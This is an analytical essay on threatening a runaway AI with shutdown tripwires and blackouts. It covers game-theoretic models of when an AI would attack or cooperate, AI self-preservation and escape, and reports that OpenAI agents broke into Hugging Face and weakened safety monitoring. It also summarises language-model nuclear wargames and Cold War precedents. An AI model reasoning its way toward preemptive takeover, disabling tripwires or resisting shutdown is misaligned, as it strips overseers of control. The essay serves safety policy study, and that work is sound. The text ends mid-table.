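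Drills help only after someone notices the problem, and officials also have to hear about it. The House bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's proposed 48-hour limit is much better, but it would also help only after the company knew. When OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing in July, they had already broken into Hugging Face.

The hardest case is when nobody is left to give the order, or nobody can reach the people who would carry it out. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic breakers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so harmful, but he thinks breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful if a loss of control had destroyed people's ability to contain the AI. He also suggests that a wide shutdown might have to be the default when people cannot coordinate and no other instructions arrive.

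A doomsday tripwire would be reserved for use after human control had failed. The device could have trouble distinguishing an AI attack from a solar storm that cut off communications. Like other dead man's switches, it would also fail to trigger if an AI could imitate the expected signal.

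## The case that threatening an AI would fail or provoke it

Gruetzemacher's food reserves and the doomsday tripwire are both meant to make an AI expect a shutdown and hold back. Some writers doubt that a runaway AI would respond to that expectation as a government does, and others fear that it would attack first. The two objections apply to different AIs, because a threat can provoke only an AI that notices it and has something to lose. Nobody can say in advance which kind would escape, so the designer of a tripwire has to answer both objections.

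### Threats that miss

MIRI's last condition for deterrence between states is that the target responds to costs and benefits. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, doubt that a highly capable AI outside human control would meet this condition, because it is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence relies on. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force might have little effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

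Their point about copying is stronger than their point about incentives. They describe the AI as self-preserving, and an AI that works to keep itself running considers what it could lose, at least when its survival is at stake. But an AI with copies in thirty countries loses little when one country destroys its own grid. That threat fails because it is too small, so a threat to most of the copies might still work.

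Generous and colleagues want the United States to study rogue AI on a computer cut off from outside networks and to prepare specialist teams. They also want more secrecy about defensive methods, because developers train AI on published descriptions of them. These measures would help contain a rogue AI rather than deter it.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

Shutdown is a threat only to an AI that would rather keep running, but many AIs might prefer that without fearing death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Work cited in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) provides some experimental support. Game-playing agents trained to be curious learned to avoid dying, even though death only sent them back to the start of the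 game, because the start had become too familiar.

Conitzer examines the opposite design, an AI whose main goal is to be switched off and which does useful work only while it can't achieve that. The AI would sit inside two nested enclosures, with a shutdown button between them. Developers would make the outer enclosure as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to reach the button. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the AI down if the AI visits it even once. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access would then use it to switch itself off. Conitzer calls this a type of tripwire that the AI wants to set off.

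A doomsday tripwire would reward an AI that wants to be shut down. If blowing up the transformers were its easiest route to being switched off, it would have a reason to do what the tripwire is meant to deter. Conitzer does not discuss devices that damage society, but he worries that an AI might shut itself down by "blowing up the world". He adds that, under some theories of rational choice, an AI might help similar AIs to shut down, because its choice is evidence of what they would do for it. A device that switched off every datacentre would shut them all down at once.

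Developers who had deliberately built such an AI would know not to threaten it with shutdown. But training can also produce goals nobody intended, which is a bigger problem because people may not know whether an escaped AI would regard a shutdown as a punishment, a reward or neither.

### Why bargaining might break down

An AI that does want to continue could attack before anyone carries out the threat. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard theory of war to ask how likely this is. He starts from the fact that most conflicts never become violent. War destroys things the two sides could have divided between them, so there is usually some deal both prefer.

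Suppose people and an AI each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. The winner takes the remaining 80 per cent, so each side would get 40 per cent on average. Any deal that gives each side more than 40 per cent is better for both than fighting.

In this simple version, a doomsday tripwire helps keep the peace. If it raised the destruction from war to 60 per cent, each side could expect only 20 per cent from fighting, and both would accept a much wider range of deals. The argument that a tripwire provokes war therefore depends on the ways bargaining can fail.

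An AI and people could fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a conflict. If the AI puts its chance at 80 per cent and people put theirs at 70, and a conflict would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, the AI wants at least 64 per cent of them and people want at least 56, so no deal can satisfy both. A tripwire that raised the destruction to 60 per cent would make a deal possible, because the AI would settle for 32 per cent and people for 28. But it would not do so if the AI was 95 per cent sure of winning and expected to disarm the tripwire first. The AI would then hold out for 76 per cent, while people would concede at most 72.

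Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fare in a war, and nobody has fought a war against an AI. Each side also has a reason to bluff. Many people may assume that AIs will always be docile. They would then put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see no need to bargain.

The other way is for one side to be gaining power so fast that its promises are worthless. Suppose that people and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both years' resources and give the winner the remaining 160. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, but only 5 per cent next year, because the AI is improving. If they fight now, they can expect 128 units. If they make peace, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year, the AI could expect 76 units from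 a war, so it would leave them at most 24. Peace therefore brings them at most 124, so they do better to attack now. The AI could offer them more for next year, but nothing would force it to keep its promise.

An off switch can put the AI in the same position. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 5 per cent chance once engineers finish the switch, it does better to attack before then. Goldstein says that bargains over off switches are unusually hard to strike because agreeing to one weakens the AI in every later dispute. He compares them to bargains over high ground that would give its holder a military advantage.

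A very destructive device might provoke the AI less than one that did little damage. If using the device destroyed half of next year's resources, people could expect only 47.5 units from a war and might offer the AI up to 52.5 to avoid one. The AI could then get as much as 152.5 units by waiting, compared with 128 by attacking. But it would have to trust people to offer that much after they had gained the advantage.

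Goldstein also doubts that people and AIs could keep a war limited. Human enemies often observe limits, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because both sides have similar things to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its datacentres may stand inside human cities. He mentions a remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that enemies publish "price lists" for attacks. A list for AI might match each human city to a particular cluster of computers. This threat would be more graduated than a doomsday tripwire, but it would work only if the AI cared about those computers.

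The bargaining model covers AIs with roughly human levels of power. Goldstein excludes dramatically stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing in a war, much as a person loses nothing by stepping on an anthill. A commenter on the forum version, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, compares AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. That may be right about an AI that no longer needs anything people can damage. But an AI that still depended on certain datacentres could change its plans if it learned that people had wired them with explosives.

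### When fighting pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns a reward *r* in every period that it runs. People shut it down with probability *p* in each period unless it has taken over. It values a reward in the next period at a fraction γ (gamma) of the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient AI. Taking over costs it *C* once and removes the risk of shutdown for good. Its two options are worth:

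- **Cooperating:** *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- **Fighting:** −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ)

The AI's incentive to fight, written Δ (delta), is the value of fighting minus the value of cooperating.

If a period is a year, *r* is 1, γ is 0.9 and *C* is 5, fighting is worth 4. When the yearly risk of shutdown is 10 per cent, cooperating is worth 5.26, so Δ is −1.26 and the AI cooperates. When the risk is 50 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.82, so Δ is 2.18 and the AI fights. The AI starts to fight when the risk passes about 17 per cent.

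Saklakov argues that peace cannot be stable if both sides know that Δ is zero or more. People who trusted such an AI would risk losing everything, so they would do better to shut it down first. The AI would expect this and have no reason to cooperate. If Δ is negative, mutual trust can last because neither side gains by breaking it.

The argument holds *p* fixed, but Saklakov remarks that an AI which expected an attack would in effect face a higher *p*. Each side's fear could then increase the other's. For example, an AI that put the risk at 10 per cent would cooperate, but if a government debate about shutting it down raised its estimate to 20 per cent, it would do better to fight. People who realised this would have more reason to shut it down.

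A doomsday tripwire can affect both *C* and *p*. It raises the cost of a takeover if it fires during one. But it also raises the risk to an AI that cooperates if it can fire by mistake, or if an obedient AI might set it off. The table adds two invented devices to the example.

| Device | *C* | *p* | Value of fighting | Value of cooperating | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% | 4 | 5.26 | −1.26 |
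| Fires only during a takeover | 6 | 10% | 3 | 5.26 | −2.26 |
| Also fires at cooperative AIs | 6 | 30% | 3 | 2.70 | +0.30 |

The tripwire that never misfires makes the AI more peaceful. The one that sometimes misfires makes fighting just as bad for the AI, but it leads an otherwise cooperative AI to attack because obeying no longer keeps it safe. Schelling's guard dog has the same fault if it also bites people who don't trespass.

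Patient AIs are harder to deter. If γ is 0.99, the AI would give up almost 49 years' reward to remove a 1 per cent annual risk of shutdown. An aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want, would not fight, because Saklakov assigns it an effectively infinite penalty for harming people. But people might still shut it down because they couldn't verify its incentives, since he cites results showing that working out an agent's best plan can be computationally intractable.

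### Trade instead of threats

If threats make an AI feel less safe, people could try giving it more to gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a similar conflict, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little to keep people safe.

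With these rights, people and AIs could make many small deals that benefit both. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from this trade would far exceed the gains from war, for the same reasons that trade tends to promote peace between countries. They defend the rights as a way to protect people, and they set aside the question of whether AIs deserve them.

The argument depends on how much an AI gains from trading with people. Suppose that a takeover would bring an AI a single gain of 100, that trade brings it 15 a year, and that it values each year's gain at 0.9 times the previous year's. The trade is worth 150 in total, so the AI prefers peace. If it later learns to do most of the work itself and trade brings it only 5 a year, the total falls to 50, and a takeover is worth more. Salib and Goldstein discuss the limits of AI rights as well as their promise, and this limit would apply to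 the most capable AIs. Mohseni's bargaining model has the same weakness, since people lose leverage as an AI comes to need them less.

Rights could also make the shift in power worse. An AI that can own property can buy computers and become stronger, so the agreement could undermine itself in the way Goldstein describes. But an AI with property also has something to lose besides its existence. A court could fine it or confiscate some of its computers, which are much smaller threats than a national blackout and much easier to carry out.

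*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger form of legal personhood, in which an AI would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, just as nobody may violate a person's bodily integrity. Explosives under the AI's datacentre would breach this right, so a society could hardly offer the AI such a contract and keep its tripwire. The paper considers the objection that a superintelligence might sign the contract while it was useful and break it later. It answers that the AI would still have rational reasons to prefer peace, but those reasons would also have to hold as the AI became more independent.

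### Agents that refuse threats

Some agents might understand a threat and still refuse to give in. In the earlier game, the company gave in to the government's device to get 5 instead of 0. Now suppose the company refuses all threats, whatever the consequences. If the government builds the device anyway, the company gets 0 and the government gets 1. But a government that knew about this policy would not build the device, because it would get 2 without it. The company would then get 10. A reputation for refusing can therefore prevent threats, although a company that is threatened anyway ends up worse off than if it had given in.

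The government will rarely be certain whether its target refuses threats. If the chance that it does is *f*, the device brings the government 10 − 9*f* on average, which is more than 2 as long as *f* is below 89 per cent. That assumes the government barely minds cutting the grid. With the ruinous blackout considered earlier, *f* must be below about 0.8 per cent, so even a 1 per cent chance that the AI refuses threats on principle would rule the device out.

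Threats and refusals are both commitments, and each works best if the other side learns of it before choosing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents to commit too early. He is concerned with agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. So if two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins.

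Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on which acts earlier in time. An agent that thinks for longer may discover its opponent's commitment and have to adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, neither can back down.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullying, but they have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

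Different rules for a fair bargain can clash. Suppose that agent A can gain up to 5 units without reducing agent B's gain, and that B loses 2 units for each further unit A gains. Each can get at most 10. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If B follows the Nash solution and A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each regards the other's demand as bullying and punishes it, so they end up at war even though both believe they are being reasonable.

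Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could make a commitment permanent by altering its own code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could escape the problem, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the solution might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

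A doomsday tripwire without an override is a commitment of this kind. If a government armed one while an AI was adopting a policy of never yielding, the country would lose its grid and the AI would carry on wherever it still had power. The government could announce the device some time before arming it so that both sides could reconsider, but the delay would also give an AI time to strike first.

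### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can at least test how existing models respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

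Nuclear threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and alerts as well as strikes, where he could observe the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. In the few cases where deterrence succeeded, the side making the threat had already shown that it would follow through.

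Believing a threat did not reliably make a model back down. Two copies of Claude had high credibility when they played each other, yet their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were also credible to each other, but played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, often by escalating sharply when defeat was near. This fits the argument about preemption, since an AI that expects to be shut down on a known date also has a deadline. But the two sets of games used different crises, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of deadlines.

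A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. If a tripwire fired by mistake, an AI might likewise take the error for a deliberate attack.

The game's rules explain some of the aggression. Whichever side escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded immediately lost points. Payne did not run the same games with human players, but he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

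The threats were also against imaginary countries, and nothing in the games put the models' own operation at risk, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an AI would respond to a device that could switch it off. They are even weaker evidence about a far more capable system, which might see the advantages of a settlement sooner or find a way to make the threat harmless. Still, the games are evidence against assuming that a language model will back down because the other side has threatened something terrible.

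### Why an uncertain AI might wait

The argument about preemption is weaker if the AI might lose. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. In the example with a cost of 5, suppose instead that a takeover has only a 60 per cent chance of success and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. Attacking is then worth 0.4 instead of 4. Cooperating is worth 1.82 even if the yearly risk of shutdown is 50 per cent, so it is the better choice. At that risk, attacking would be better only if its chance of success were above about 76 per cent.

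A tripwire could create this kind of doubt. An AI that had found and disarmed four devices might not know whether there was a fifth, and one failed attempt could end its chances for good. Hiding the devices may help, as long as the AI knows that some exist.

But an AI with a reason to wait may only be waiting for better odds, as Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose its chance of success will rise from 60 to 95 per cent next year. If it cooperates this year and attacks next year, its expected payoff is 2.60, even allowing for a 50 per cent chance that people shut it down first. That is more than it could expect from attacking now or cooperating for ever. People would gain a year, which they could use to limit further increases in the AI's abilities, as Goldstein recommends, or to make the device harder to disarm. If the AI's chance of success was already above 76 per cent, however,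 learning of these efforts could prompt it to attack.

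## Whether the threat would be believed

An AI deciding whether to attack now or wait has to judge whether people would really wreck their own country to stop it. In the threat game at the start, the government got 2 by yielding and only 1 by cutting the grid, so the company expected it to yield.

Suppose that the target is a runaway AI and that yielding means extinction, which is worth −10,000 to the government instead of 2. The government then prefers to cut the grid even after the AI has defied it, and would do so even if the blackout were ruinous and worth −1,000. An AI that understands this will expect the blackout, so the threat is believable without a machine to carry it out automatically. People still have to recognise the danger and act in time, but better sensors and well-drilled officials could help with that as much as a doomsday device could.

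### When people would hesitate

Officials may again lack the will to carry out the threat if they doubt that they face extinction. If a blackout were certain to stop the AI, then on the numbers above, cutting the grid would be better than yielding only if the chance of extinction were more than about 10 per cent. An official who put that chance at 5 per cent would wait. If she thought the blackout had only an even chance of working, she would wait until the chance of extinction reached about 18 per cent.

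People may also hesitate if they could survive defeat. An AI might promise to keep everyone alive and fed as long as nobody touched its power supply. If the government valued life on those terms at −500, it would accept the offer rather than suffer a blackout it valued at −1,000.

An AI that wanted to avoid a blackout would have reason to take power in small steps and offer tolerable terms. Precommitment would be most useful against this kind of AI, because officials would be tempted to give in. But a trigger for such an AI is hard to write, because if it were sensitive enough to catch small steps, ordinary software would often set it off.

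People would also have no reason to carry out the threat if the AI had already spread beyond the grid. During the Cold War, philosophers similarly asked whether a country already destroyed by nuclear weapons would have any reason to fire back.

### The toxin puzzle

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, argues that a defender may need to intend retaliation to prevent an attack, even though it would be wrong to retaliate if the attack came anyway. Whether this intention is immoral is a separate question from whether anyone would believe the defender has it. That depends on whether a rational person can sincerely intend something she knows she will have no reason to do.

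*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you change your mind after midnight and don't drink the toxin.

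The million is harder to win than it sounds. You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin cannot change which. You will then have a good reason not to drink it and none to drink it. If you expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this. Kavka concludes that people cannot form intentions at will, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

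A government that threatens a useless blackout is in a similar position. It has good reason to intend the blackout today, because the intention might deter the AI, but it will have no reason to carry it out later. A bluff might work against an opponent who knew little about the government, but it would be less likely to work against an AI that had read its officials' messages and studied how they behaved in earlier crises.

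The puzzle still has no agreed solution. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the action it produced was irrational, so a rational player could not take it.

### Gauthier and Lewis on useless retaliation

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation because it offers the best prospects overall, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. A rational leader could then sincerely threaten to retaliate, and others would have reason to believe the threat.

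David Lewis disagreed. His *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) treats forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow as separate acts. Forming the intention can be right even though it may cause a retaliation that is wrong. On this view, a government could be right to make itself willing to black out the country, but wrong to do it. Kavka took the same side. But the toxin puzzle shows how hard it is to form such an intention while knowing that it would be wrong to act on it. Lewis suggests that a person would have to implant in themselves a desire that conflicted with their other desires.

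Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of his defence. His new test was whether keeping a commitment leaves you better off than if you had never made it. He still thought it rational to drink the toxin, because someone who forms the intention and drinks ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than never having formed the intention.

A failed threat does not normally pass this test. In the original game, a government that carries out its threat gets 1, but it would have got 2 by making no threat. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent would not carry out such a threat and, knowing this, could not sincerely make it.

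He makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm that always punishes rivals for cutting prices may lose money on one occasion but gain from the policy overall. Suppose the government makes ten threats and nine succeed. Each success gives it 10 instead of 2, a total gain of 72. It loses only 1 by carrying out the tenth threat, so the policy leaves it better off. If the tenth threat were a ruinous blackout worth −1,000, however, the government would lose 1,002 on it and be much worse off than without the policy.

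Gauthier argues that no rational agent can knowingly and sincerely issue an "apocalyptic threat", meaning one that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. A doomsday tripwire is a threat of this kind whenever firing it would not save anyone.

The toxin puzzle is an argument against relying on leaders' resolve, and it may even favour a machine. Gauthier imagines someone who earns the billionaire's million by being tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin in the morning. Gauthier thinks this would be rational if the billionaire accepted it as proof of intention and no less unpleasant method would work. Kavka's version has to forbid such arrangements because they would make the money easy to earn. A tripwire also binds people who could not trust themselves to carry out the threat, but if it has an override, they face the same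 choice as before.

### Why retaliation might not look useless

Lewis also argued that the paradox has little to do with real nuclear deterrence, because no leader could know that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance. After a large attack, a president would know that many bombs had exploded, but not how much of the country would survive or what the enemy might do next. A counterattack might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, or help to end the war. The president could therefore intend to retaliate only if it seemed useful, and that conditional intention would still be frightening enough to deter an attack.

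Officials facing a runaway AI would be similarly uncertain. They might believe it had copied itself abroad but not know whether the copies worked or could run without the original. If extinction was otherwise certain, a blackout would be worth trying even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of stopping the AI, because people would have little left to lose. The threat of a blackout could then be credible without a machine to carry it out.

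The argument is much weaker if the AI would leave people alive. A government that values life under the AI at −500 would not choose a blackout worth −1,000, even if the blackout was sure to work. Lewis was also writing about Soviet leaders, whom he thought cautious and easy to deter. The language models in Payne's nuclear games seldom backed down, but they had nothing real to lose.

### Leaving the response to chance

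If nobody would believe that a government would certainly wreck its grid, the government could instead threaten a risk of wrecking it. This differs from saying that it might decide to. Schelling points out that someone who says she "may" act admits that the choice is still hers, which encourages her opponent to guess that she won't. If the opponent defies her and she does nothing, she confirms the guess.

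A risk is more convincing when the threatener does not fully control it. In Schelling's example, if someone in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other person won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it really might tip over, and neither of them can be sure he will keep his balance, the other person has a reason to row.

Schelling also imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a nuclear war. Its owner shows the enemy that the wheel will keep spinning until the enemy complies, and that nobody can stop it before then. If nothing happens on the first day, the threat is just as strong on the second, because the chance of war is the same. The daily chance has to be small, or war might start before the enemy has time to comply.

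A government could build a similar box to make an escaped AI surrender its copies. Suppose the box has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the ruinous blackout each day the AI holds out. One day's risk lowers the government's expected value by about 1, and if the AI gives in, the government gets 10 instead of 2. Running the box for a day is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-eight chance of making the AI give in. A government that would never order the blackout itself might be willing to take that risk.

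But the AI also faces only a small risk each day. It would give in to a 0.1 per cent daily chance of disaster only if it would lose about a thousand times as much in the disaster as it gained from another day of defiance. A nuclear war could have been that bad for Soviet leaders, since it would have killed them and destroyed their country. An AI with copies in other countries might lose very little in the blackout, and the box would then endanger its owner far more than the AI. If the AI held out for a year, the chance of a blackout in that time would be about 31 per cent.

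Schelling adds that a crisis can create this kind of risk without anyone building a box. Leaders act on poor information, messages get lost and subordinates misuse their authority. An AI that provoked an emergency might similarly fear that frightened operators would shut down far more than the government had ordered. The danger would be credible even if everyone knew the government did not want a general blackout, but nobody could say in advance how large it was.

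### What the Soviet Union built

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders, came into service in 1985. Thompson (2009) describes it in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* with the help of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter.

Perimeter stayed mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found signs of one, it checked whether it could still reach the military's General Staff. If it could, and there were no more signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down. If it couldn't reach them, it gave the power to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. If that person decided to launch, special missiles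 would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear weapons.

The last step therefore depended on someone who might refuse. Yarynich told Thompson that the people in the bunker "can" launch, and stressed the word. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, he said he didn't know. Yarynich also said that the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human involvement.

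Other accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, says that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was automated. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin said nobody needed to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was off and that people would activate it only in a crisis. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites another general, Andrian Danilevich, who said the Soviets had explored automatic launch but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said the Soviets had deployed it. Even in the accounts that describe a more automatic system,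 people had to switch it on first.

Perimeter was a poor deterrent because the Americans didn't know about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. The Soviet military had not even told its own arms negotiators. American intelligence tracked a test in November 1984, in which one missile radioed a launch order to another, but according to Blair the test looked like an ordinary exercise.

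The secrecy was partly deliberate. Thompson reports that the Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But his sources said the system's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If radar showed what might be an attack, leaders who trusted Perimeter could switch it on and wait, because they knew the country could still retaliate if the attack was real. Without it, they would have felt more pressure to launch at once.

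A tripwire for AI might calm officials in the same way. Officials who were confident that it would work even if an AI killed them or cut them off would have less reason to order a blackout on weak evidence. This benefit doesn't require the AI to believe the threat, but it does require a device that can still stop the AI after a delay, which is less likely if the AI uses the time to spread.

The United States relied more on people. It kept aircraft in the air with crews who could order a retaliatory strike, and it told the Soviets about them. According to Blair, some American commanders also had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A government worried about AI could similarly name deputies who would take over the power to order a shutdown if it lost its leaders. This would give it some protection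 without leaving the decision to a machine.

### Bridges, missile silos and chip plants

Perimeter threatened an enemy's country, but a doomsday tripwire is closer to a threat to destroy one's own property. Some threats of that kind have been practical enough for armies to prepare. During the Cold War, Switzerland kept explosives in many of its bridges and tunnels. John McPhee's *La Place de la Concorde Suisse* (1984) gives an official figure of 3,000 demolition points.

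Switzerland's threat to destroy its own bridges and tunnels was believable because carrying it out would have helped the defenders. Blowing up a bridge slows an invading army, so soldiers would have had a reason to do it even after deterrence had failed. Destroying the Alpine tunnels would also have deprived Germany of a rail route to Italy that it used during the Second World War. It is hard to know how much the threat influenced Germany, which had other reasons not to invade.

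The Soviet military had a similar plan for its missiles. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that if a conventional attack threatened to overrun the silos, the standard procedure was to destroy them and the missiles inside instead of launching. Troops had mines ready but would have put them in the silos only when the danger was close. This avoided leaving explosives beside nuclear missiles for years, but it required enough warning to install the mines. People might not get that much warning before an AI escaped.

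In the same interview, the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev described the opposite danger. He thought American Pershing II missiles in Europe were very destabilising because their crews would have to launch any that were about to be captured. Officials who thought an AI was about to disable their tripwire might feel the same pressure to set it off first.

A 2021 proposal for Taiwan comes closer to an automatic tripwire. In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced computer chips, if China invaded. China depends on chips from these plants, so losing them would damage its economy even if the invasion succeeded. To make the threat more believable, McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would carry it out once an invasion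 was confirmed.

Destroying the plants would help Taiwan's soldiers much less than blowing up a bridge would, and it would ruin an industry that the survivors would need. The threat might therefore be believed only if a machine would carry it out. Taiwanese officials have not welcomed the idea. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said there was no need to destroy the plants because they could not make advanced chips without equipment and materials from abroad. If he was right, the plants would lose most of their value to China anyway, and explosives would add little to the deterrent.

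These cases suggest that threatening to destroy one's own property works best when the attacker wants it intact and cannot easily replace it. A datacentre full of advanced chips might meet both conditions for a runaway AI, which would have much less interest in the surrounding region's household electricity supply. A threat to destroy the datacentre would therefore be easier to believe than a threat to destroy the national grid, because carrying it out would harm people less and might set the AI back just as much.

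### How belief could erode

A tripwire could lose its credibility over time. The Swiss army removed the explosives from its bridges after the Cold War, which was sensible once an invasion seemed unlikely. But after a long period without an AI emergency, a government might dismantle its tripwire just as AI was becoming more capable.

The people who work with a safety device may also bypass it without telling anyone. After the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, its chief electronics technician testified that managers had kept the general alarm from sounding automatically so that false alarms would not wake the crew. According to Thompson, in 1962 the US defence secretary ordered locks with numerical codes for every nuclear weapon, but Strategic Air Command found them irritating and set all the codes to zeros. The Defense Department did not find out until 1977.

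Sensors connected to explosives under a transformer could give frequent false warnings without setting off the explosives, forcing engineers to stop work and investigate. The engineers might then make the sensors less sensitive, or disconnect them during maintenance and forget to reconnect them. An AI with access to the maintenance records could learn of this before the government did.

Governments also have good reasons to keep an override, even though an AI might then expect somebody to use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists threats and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI systems that can bind themselves. Its suggested remedies include keeping people in the loop and limiting the power to make commitments, which would also make a tripwire safer.

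A capable AI may also expect to disable the device. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, so a designer cannot assume that a more capable AI would leave a tripwire alone. A government would want to convince the AI that the device works, but revealing the details would also help the AI attack it. The government could demonstrate one device on a spare transformer and hide the others, but it could not test the full response without causing the blackout.

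These doubts compound, because the device works only if the owners have maintained it, officials let it fire and the AI fails to disable it. Suppose the AI puts the chance of each at 80 per cent. If the three are independent, it expects the device to work about 51 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent needed to deter the company in the original game. If the AI improves and now sees only a 40 per cent chance that it would fail to disable the device, the figure falls to about 26 per cent. The threat would then deter it only if it stood to lose almost three times as much as it could gain.

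The AI's estimate could also be wrong. If it mistakenly thought it had disabled every device, it would attack and the devices would fire. People would suffer the blackout because the AI had not believed a real threat.

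## Whether cutting power or networks would stop the AI, and what it would cost people

Once a tripwire has fired, the AI's earlier beliefs about it no longer matter. The device can then only contain the AI, so its value depends on how much of the AI it stops and how many people the blackout kills. A power cut might stop an AI confined to one known building, but it would do far less against one with copies in thousands of homes and several countries.

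### An AI at a known address

Colgan and colleagues set out their six responses as a ladder, with the reason each might fail:

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
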